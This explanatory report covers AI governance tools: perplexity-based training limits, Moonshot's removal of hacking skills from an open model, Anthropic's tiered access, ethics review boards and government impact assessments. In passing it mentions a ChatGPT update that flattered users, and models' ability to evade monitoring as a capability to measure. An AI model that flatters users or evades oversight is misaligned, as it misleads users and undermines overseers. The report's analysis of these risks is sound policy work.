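Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

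Take a text of three words, each of them one token, to which a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{64}\right)^{-1/3} = \sqrt[3]{64} = 4$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 in this example.

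OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

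Perplexity has an important advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. Companies that agree on a limit may therefore have little time to develop the safeguards they need to go beyond it.

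The acceleration could be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. He also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little by this measure, though they came out almost three years apart. Anyone who has used both would find it hard to accept that their abilities are so similar.

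### Kaplan's reply

Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. This is the first of three objections in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also includes Anthropic's own loss curve. The table compares the losses of four OpenAI models (lower means better prediction) with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary.

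| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can move the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect this once the number becomes a limit. His third is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". The ChatGPT update that flattered users is a mild example of what can go wrong in reinforcement learning, since its training rewarded answers that people liked. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single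 AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods and might then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

Kaplan still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it can give an early warning. He would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

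### A limit that rivals can check

A company that stops on its own may fall behind. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Companies would probably pause more readily if they could confirm that their rivals had stopped too. They cannot confirm this when rivals have only promised to wait until safeguards are "adequate", because each company decides for itself what is adequate. An inspector who has the model and the test text can recalculate a perplexity without having to judge what is adequate. So even a crude number may help companies reach an agreement where a more sensible but vaguer standard would not.

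The present figures cannot do this, because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code. Their models also divide text differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), a LessWrong post by Davidmanheim, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity and makes them look closer to a limit. If another model divides the three-word text above into six tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, 1/64, its perplexity is

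$$\left(\tfrac{1}{64}\right)^{-1/6} = \sqrt[6]{64} = 2$$

The second model's perplexity is half as high, even though it is no better at predicting the text. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

The companies would also need a common test text, which an outside body would have to keep secret. A developer close to the limit would want its model to seem worse at prediction, and could arrange that more easily if it knew the text.

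Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan's reply proposes placing evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators could also check what perplexity doesn't measure, such as the amount of reinforcement learning. Perplexity would make more sense as a trigger for their tests than as the limit itself.

None of this would reveal much about misuse. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key", a code that gives software access to an online service. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how readily they help an attacker. A developer has to test a model on the dangerous task to find out how readily it would help.

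### What Kimi's hacking score measures

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, or parameters, so that anyone could download the model and run it on their own computers. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, mostly reinforcement learning.

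The extra training also made the model better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both from the version it meant to release, but kept general programming tasks.

It then compared the versions on its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. To succeed, it had to get past the usual protections, take control of the program and make it run commands the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of Kimi K3 and of a rival open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

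| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, before removal of attack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

This is good evidence that removing the material made a difference. Moonshot compared two versions of the same model, which companies rarely do in public, and the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model had scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Training on ordinary code can evidently teach a model most of what it needs to write an attack.

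The drop may matter even less to a patient attacker. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that solves 81% of tasks in three attempts would solve about 42% in one, 89% in four and 94% in five, which is more than the unrestricted version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less. Still, an attacker who runs the model on their own computer can keep trying, and each attempt takes little more than electricity and time.

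It is also unclear how well the test represents real attacks. An attacker may have to find a flaw without a hint or source code, get into a network, avoid detection and turn access into money. A model could be very good at the part Moonshot tested and mediocre at the others, or the reverse. The score also does not distinguish attackers from defenders. A hospital's security team can use the same skill to check whether a newly announced flaw affects its servers.

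Moonshot justifies the release partly by that benefit, arguing that an open model can help people who audit old software that rarely gets a security review. It also says it does not want open models to advance the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders cannot check the comparison because it comes from an internal test.

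Even if the comparison is correct, the threshold "behind the best closed models" rises as closed models get better at hacking, so the rule permits more dangerous open ones. The rule also ignores that the provider of a closed model can block a user or withdraw the model, while nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. Users can also train an open model further, and may be able to restore some of the hacking skill that Moonshot removed.

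A better measure of potential misuse would test people with and without the model. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how this could work for biological weapons. Novices would carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with access to a model and some without, and researchers would compare their success rates:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{success rate with the model} - \text{success rate without it}$$

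How much a model helps someone cause harm depends partly on whether they could get the same help from a search engine and on how well the model explains each step to a beginner, so a weaker model could add more risk than one with a higher score. Some developers specify in advance, in their safety frameworks, that certain capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make weapons.

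Such experiments are expensive and therefore small. If 100 novices took part, and six of the 50 with the model succeeded compared with three of the 50 without it, the model would appear to double the success rate. But even if it had no effect, nine successes would split at least that unevenly in its favour about 24% of the time. An experiment with novices is also weak evidence of what an expert could do with the model, and it measures what people could do with help but not how many want to do it.

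### One model with two kinds of access

Anthropic dealt with this by releasing a model to everyone but restricting who may use its most dangerous skills. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that Mythos does not have those safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has authorised, through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

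A test of the underlying model's hacking ability would give both products the same score, although an anonymous attacker would find them very different to use. Anthropic's approach is a form of context-sensitive review, which judges a system by its particular use, users and the people it affects, not by one general score. In terms of the hospital example, Anthropic is trying to reduce the number of attackers $A$ without losing too many of the defenders $D$.

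Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants intend to do harm. Reviewers reject 15 of them and 98 of the 980 honest applicants. The share of people with bad intentions falls from 2% of applicants to about 0.6% of approved users. But five of them now have a model without the usual safeguards, and 98 defenders or researchers don't have the tool they asked for. Whether this is a good result depends on how much damage the five could do and how much the 98 would have prevented, which the rejection rate doesn't measure.

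Anthropic has to make these decisions itself, and it has a commercial interest in them. Its announcement invites organisations pursuing "beneficial applications". A hospital that tests its own servers clearly fits, but reasonable reviewers could disagree about a company that sells hacking tools to police forces. They might also unintentionally favour large customers over small ones. The EU's power to designate models involves discretion too, but the law lists the criteria, and a developer can later ask the Commission to reconsider. Companies could adopt similar protections by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting someone outside the sales and product teams hear appeals.

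Reviewers are likely to exclude people who look unusual to them. The announcement refers to organisations, but volunteers maintain much widely used software and may have no employer to apply through. A small clinic may have no security staff to fill in the forms, and a new research group has no track record. These defenders can still use Fable, but its safeguards may block some of the requests they most need. A numeric rule can also exclude people unfairly, but everyone can at least see the limit.

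Verification also relies heavily on what applicants say. A reviewer can confirm that a company exists and employs the applicant, but it is much harder to confirm what the company will do with the model next month, or what one employee will do with a password. Someone planning an attack has every reason to call it defensive testing, and the work may look the same until the program reaches a computer whose owner never agreed to the test. Because Anthropic runs the model on its own systems, it can look for signs of such attacks and withdraw access, which Moonshot cannot do with a model that people have downloaded. Closer monitoring would catch more abuse, but it would also show Anthropic its customers' unfixed security weaknesses, and some hospitals and banks might reasonably refuse to allow that.

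Careful vetting also matters less when applicants have alternatives. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks, and anyone Anthropic turns away, whether an attacker or a volunteer trying to secure software, can download it without explaining what they want it for.

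## Ethics review before a project starts

Moonshot looked for ways to limit its model's hacking skills only after extra training had produced them. In anticipatory review, people discuss possible harms at the start of a project, before anyone builds or releases a system. Company ethics staff often hear about a product too late to change its design, and early review tries to avoid this. The best-documented example is at Stanford University, where applicants for certain AI grants must discuss the risks with a panel before they get the money.

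### The case for reviewing early

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, wrote in 1982 that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, suggest that people often miss harms because of what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called a failure of imagination, an inability to picture the future fully enough to foresee what will happen. For example, developers first built general software for labelling text as positive or negative to assess product reviews, and others later used it to predict suicidal intent. A good score on product reviews would not have helped anyone foresee the second use.

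Boyarskaya and colleagues doubt that a general checklist can fix this, because it ignores differences between technologies and the people they affect. They want developers to think about particular uses, and about people who never chose to use the system, such as an academic whom strangers rate on a website. They draw on four dimensions of responsible innovation that Jack Stilgoe and two colleagues set out in 2013:

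- Anticipation means thinking systematically about how people might use a technology and whose interests might conflict.
- Reflexivity means questioning one's own assumptions, for instance that a general-purpose algorithm is neutral.
- Inclusion means bringing the people a technology may affect into the discussion, not just guessing what they would say.
- Responsiveness means changing the work in light of what one learns.

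Collingridge's point also counts against early review. If nobody can foresee a harm, a panel that meets before the project starts can only guess. Early review is worth the trouble if outsiders can foresee many of the harms that the project team overlooks.

### How Stanford's review works

American universities already have institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in research. But federal rules tell these boards not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Much AI research involves no human participants at all, so it goes ahead without any ethics review. Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the procedure:

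1. Researchers submit a statement of at least a page with their grant proposal. It covers risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. It also gives principles for reducing those risks and explains how the research design follows them.
2. The funder judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The panel has included philosophers, anthropologists, physicians and computer scientists. Each reader writes comments and scores their level of concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the score.
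4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must respond.
5. Those researchers reply in writing, often with a commitment to do something differently. The panellists can accept the reply or ask for more.
6. The panel makes a recommendation, and the funder releases the money. The funder keeps the final decision.

The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. Applicants must now explain how their design reduces each risk, because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

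One team planned to build AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the software might do best by focusing on students who were easy to retain, at the expense of poorer students, who drop out more often. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness had a similar fault, but this time the panel spotted it before anyone had trained a model. The team committed to consulting experts in educational equity and testing the tutors with diverse groups. The panel also asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and the team agreed to design them for classrooms with a teacher present.

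Another exchange with the panel achieved less. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work recognised that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance, but proposed no specific safeguards. After two rounds of discussion, the researchers promised that every paper they published would explain the design's privacy protections and why they matter. The panel accepted this promise, which may influence other researchers but would not restrain an employer who bought a version without the protections.

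### What researchers said had changed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It required a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel raised at least one risk missing from the researchers' statement.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and got answers from 23 projects. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 37% to 77%.

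"Influenced" can mean many things, so the interviews are more informative. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change they had made, including one who had made privacy the main research question. Six said it was too early to tell but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect on their design. The last said the panel's comments might have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data, so even a review at the funding stage can come too late.

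These findings rely on researchers' own accounts. Nobody measured their attitudes beforehand or compared them with similar researchers who had no review, and a few had applied to the programme partly because it included one. People who had just received a grant also had some reason to be polite about the process, although the interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme. Comparing each original proposal with the research the team eventually did would be a better test of the effect.

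Later evidence shows that the review has lasted but reveals little about its effects. Stanford HAI (2024), the university institute whose AI grants go through the review, reported in a letter to the US National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. The statement form now includes examples and questions, which the first researchers had asked for.

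The letter describes one project where these examples made a difference. Researchers who planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. When the panel pressed them for stronger safeguards, they consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for more help. In response, the panel developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The letter does not say how many other projects changed or whether they kept their commitments. The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022), which made recommendations to funders and publishers across computing, found "little if any empirical data" on whether such measures work.

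### Impact statements without a review

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, tried a much lighter approach by requiring every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, including possible harms. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work, and some statements read only "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

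Words for positive things appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words for negative things 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure because it misses benefits that authors only imply. But closer reading also suggests an emphasis on benefits. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of the papers before the conference and found authors who treated any use of their method as a benefit, or blamed possible harms entirely on malicious users. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, studied a sample of 300 statements. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, 24% discussed bias and 19% privacy, but only 6% discussed effects on labour.

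Authors had little reason to write better statements, because the official guidance was brief and no rule set a standard of quality. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. Some found the thinking valuable, though, and 16% sought outside help.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which asks, among other things, whether the authors discussed potential negative impacts. They can do so anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counts towards the page limit, which leaves less room for results. The statements were compulsory for only one year, too short a time to show how much better guidance could have improved them. Still, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found much the same weaknesses in its field. Many authors wrote no statement, and others did not engage with the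 ethics of their work.

Grant applications could prompt this thinking earlier, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria usually stress public benefit. Applicants therefore have little incentive to mention possible harms. Stanford's panel changes that incentive somewhat, because it may raise a risk the applicant leaves out.

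Adding reviewers at the end of a project does not seem to be enough. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, whose reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. It looked at 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each.

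| What changed in relation to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In the 25 cases whose reviews Nishi and colleagues read closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Nishi and colleagues could not see projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag, so they may have underestimated its effect, but some of the 76 papers may have changed for unrelated reasons.

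This 17% and Stanford's 58% measure different things, so they do not show that early review works three times as well. Nishi and colleagues looked for actual changes, and only in papers where a reviewer had raised a concern. The nearest Stanford figure is the four of 16 interviewees who could name a change, and that is self-reported. Reviewing earlier very probably helps, since a team can change a plan more easily than a finished experiment, but nobody has measured how much it helps.

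### Helping engineers think of harms

Most engineers who build AI products never face an ethics review panel, so researchers have tried to help them foresee harms on their own. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that works alongside the software people use to write prompts for a language model. It compares each prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and shows a stronger warning when more of them resemble the prompt. The user can then open a list of possible uses and harms generated by a language model, or build a branching diagram that leads from uses to the people affected and then to harms. For a prompt that gives feedback on school essays, one suggested harm is that students may feel their teacher is no longer responding to them personally.

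The warning is itself a fixed metric that uses similarity to past incidents as a proxy for risk. It can miss a new kind of harm because no report resembles it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a teacher who wants help with marking gets articles mostly about students who cheat. The generated lists and the diagram partly make up for this because they do not depend on a similar past incident.

The evaluation compared the full tool against existing resources and a version without the diagram. Its 42 participants were volunteers from one large technology company. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, suspect that tools like this work best for people who already care about responsible AI, who are also more likely to volunteer. They observed one organisation where data scientists mostly ignored the forms and training that a governance team had carefully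 prepared. One data scientist immediately said that a project had "no responsible AI concerns".

Nahar and colleagues tried to reach such people with "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of surprising and severe harm caused by the reader's own system. A language model generates them in several steps designed to identify people whom developers tend to forget. In one story, maintenance software puts off repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the one disabled employee who needs it gets trapped inside.

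In a test of the stories, 29 practitioners looked for possible harms from their own projects. The test was advertised as a study of machine-learning evaluation in general, to attract people with little interest in ethics. Everyone did a first task without stories. For a second task, which covered a different kind of unfairness, some received sticky stories and others received ordinary ones of similar length that a language model wrote from a single simple prompt.

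| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The difference between the groups is large, and having something to read can't fully explain it, because both groups read stories. One participant at first rejected the idea that a code-writing tool could harm society, then acknowledged that it might work less well on code written by people who do not use English. But spending more time can reflect confusion as well as thought, and a longer list of harms is not necessarily more accurate. The system is designed to pick the most severe stories, so it may also draw attention to dramatic harms over likely ones, and one reader called a story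 "a little far-fetched".

Two months later the researchers emailed 25 participants and received nine replies. The six from the sticky-story group described actions such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, checking labels more strictly and rewriting a product's terms. Of the three from the other group, one had changed nothing, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, and one had plans but had not acted on them. This is encouraging, but people who had done something were probably more likely to reply.

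### Comparing ideas before choosing one

A team that reviews one project at a time can easily consider only how to make that project safer. Comparing several ideas lets the team pick a different one. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, tested this approach with 15 professionals in four teams, who imagined working for an education company. Each person rated six product ideas as high, medium or low on 15 questions about value, cost, technical difficulty and possible harm. Each team then placed the ideas on a chart of risk against benefit.

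In 90-minute workshops, all four teams judged two ideas to be high in risk and low in benefit. One would grade teachers using classroom video and test scores, and the other would watch students' faces and eyes for signs of cheating. The teams generally favoured a careers adviser and a programming assistant. Ethical and commercial objections overlapped, as people who worried about filming students also noticed that the system would be expensive and would struggle to tell cheating from nervousness.

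This agreement is a good sign, but Jung and colleagues chose the ideas to cover a wide range of risk, so some comparisons were easy. The teams agreed quickly about risk and argued more about benefit, often asking who would receive it. An essay-marking system would help teachers, for instance, but schools would pay for it.

The bigger obstacle is who chooses the products. Most workshop participants said they had no part in deciding which new products their employers made. Those who did have a say said board members or investors often overruled them in favour of ambitious, risky ideas. A chart that engineers fill in will not change much if executives have already chosen the product.

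### Judging review by the standards for metrics

An ethics panel, like a metric, should be reliable. Bernstein and colleagues expected different panellists to show similar levels of concern about a proposal, but had not tested this properly. Their panellists disagreed about how readily to criticise, and at least one wanted to veto several projects. Nishi and colleagues read 25 ICLR cases closely, and in most of them only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern.

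Suppose that each reader independently has a one in four chance of noticing a particular risk. The chance that at least one of them notices it is

$$\text{two readers: } 1 - 0.75^2 \approx 44\% \qquad \text{four readers: } 1 - 0.75^4 \approx 68\%$$

Stanford's readers should agree more often than conference reviewers do, because their task is to look for ethical risks, while conference reviewers mostly judge technical quality. Some disagreement is useful, since a philosopher and a physician should notice different things. It matters more whether two panels would demand the same changes to a project, which a university could test by sending a few proposals to both.

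The panel's members are mostly professors, and it also lacks some of the people best placed to notice a risk. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community representatives an obvious limitation, and by the standard of inclusion it is a serious one. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients asked whether the city should screen applicants by algorithm at all, a more basic objection than most of the experts had raised.

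No one has shown that the harms reviewers predict tend to occur. A prevented harm leaves no evidence, as company ethics teams also found. Some warnings are also too common to be informative. Stanford HAI reports that bias came up as a risk in 80% of its projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. Researchers could guess these risks without a panel, so the panel is useful for its more specific warnings, such as the one about students who are easy to retain.

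A university could learn more by reviewing finished projects to record which predicted harms occurred and look for harms that nobody predicted. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that approval before research begins can become a hurdle to clear, and that institutions should also review research afterwards. Stanford's panel planned a narrower follow-up, in which researchers would briefly state in their annual grant reports whether the project had changed enough to need more discussion or review. The 2024 letter gives no results from these updates.

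The panel stopped none of its first 41 projects. That does not prove it never would, because a panel that rejected one project in 20 would still have about a 12% chance of passing 41 in a row. According to the 2024 letter, the panel tells the funder when it thinks a project's risks outweigh its benefits, but the letter does not say how often this has happened. Researchers who were refused could still look for money elsewhere. Most interviewees in the first evaluation wanted the panel to be able to reject an especially harmful proposal, although some engineers worried that fear of distant harms would block important research. Nishi and colleagues report that ethics reviewers' concerns led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection at NeurIPS in 2021.

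Review costs more than rerunning a test, but little compared with the research. The Stanford grants average about $420,000. If the researchers and panel together spent 20 hours on each project, at $150 an hour, the review would cost $3,000, or 0.7% of the grant. People who understand both the technology and its likely effects are harder to find than the money. Bernstein and colleagues think staff or junior researchers could check proposals first and halve the number that professors need to read.

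The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme used a similar division of labour. As *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes, applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and for one of the programme's main funding schemes, staff generally decided whether a proposal with no obvious problem needed a full check. Two or more outside experts carried out the full checks. This saves time, but a risk that neither the applicant nor the first reader imagines may never reach an expert.

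## Impact assessments required by governments

Researchers accept Stanford's review as a condition of a grant they chose to apply for. Governments can make a similar exercise compulsory by requiring an impact assessment, a documented study of a system's likely effects on people, often before anyone uses it. Canada's federal departments must already complete one for automated decision systems, and the European Union will require many public bodies to do so from December 2027. The Canadian assessment converts answers into a score that determines the department's duties, while the European one requires a written description without a score.

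### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page updated in May 2026. A department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live. The department must publish the final results and review them on a schedule.

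The risk questions add up to a raw score of at most 169 points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them gets 15% off its raw score:

$$\text{current score} = \begin{cases} \text{raw score} & \text{if mitigation is below } 80\% \\ 0.85 \times \text{raw score} & \text{if mitigation is } 80\% \text{ or more} \end{cases}$$

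The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% up. Higher levels have stricter rules on peer review and human involvement in decisions. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

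Suppose a system has a raw score of 90 and its department has earned 61 mitigation points, just under 80%. The table compares this case with two slightly different ones. In the first, the department revises its answer to the single question about the decision, which lowers the raw score by 6. In the second, it earns one more mitigation point.

| | Raw score | Mitigation | Current score | Percentage | Level |
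|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53.3% | III |
| One answer revised | 84 | 61 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| One mitigation point added | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45.3% | II |

The 62nd mitigation point probably protects people no more than the 61st did, but it takes 13.5 points off the score and relaxes the department's duties. Any system of levels has to draw lines somewhere, and the discount gives teams a reason to improve their safeguards. Two departments that give the same answers also get the same level, whereas an ethics panel might treat them differently.

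### What the points leave out

The weights are harder to defend than the cut-offs. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score zero for it and still reach 87% by earning all the others, enough for the discount. On the risk side, a system that scored the maximum for both decision and impact, and zero in the other areas, would have 60 points, or 35.5%. This would place it in Level II, which the government calls "moderate impact". A real system is unlikely to score zero in every other area, but the example shows how simple software and unproblematic data can offset serious consequences for people.

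If a department does not know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. A team that has never checked whether its system works badly for some group could therefore score lower than a team that checked and found a problem. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage departments to find the answers.

An early news article in Research Money, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, reported complaints that a questionnaire is a limited way to evaluate a system and that its score leaves room for interpretation. But a questionnaire can still help an agency that has bought software without fully understanding it, because answering the questions requires someone to find out what the software does.

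The same article reported that departments had submitted only one assessment by then, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The Canadian government has since published others on its *Open Government Portal*, including assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of software that recognised proof of vaccination in ArriveCAN, the government's border app.

Another published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a system that helps manage employment insurance work. The system's low score of 30 points, with no reduction applied, placed it at Level I. At that level, the department did not have to arrange peer review, formally analyse effects on different groups or notify clients. According to the assessment, the process gives priority to active claims, and officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. However, a client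 who has not heard of the system may not know there is a reason to ask. Outsiders can at least notice this weakness, because the department had to publish its answers.

The questionnaire keeps changing. An earlier version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. World Privacy Forum (2024) describes changes to the criteria, requirements and scoring, and reports that the officials in charge call the tool a work in progress. Revising a flawed questionnaire is sensible, but it means that people should check which version produced each score before comparing scores from different years.

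### The European description

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for welfare. The duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use a system, but only on some of them:

- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

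A private company that screens job applicants with software usually falls outside Article 27, although hiring is on the list of high-risk uses.

Before first using the system, the deployer must describe its planned use, including the duration and frequency. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer then reports the results, with a completed questionnaire, to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval.

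*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It cites late technical standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Other deployers of existing systems have no deadline unless the design changes significantly.

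The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, opposed the delay. Its *AI Omnibus* warns that providers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market before the rules start. The exemption gives them a reason to do so, because it covers later copies of a model as long as the design stays the same. A bank could apparently start using credit software in 2029 without an assessment if the vendor had first sold that model in 2027. This fits badly with the purpose of Article 27, since the risks depend on how the bank uses the software and on whom.

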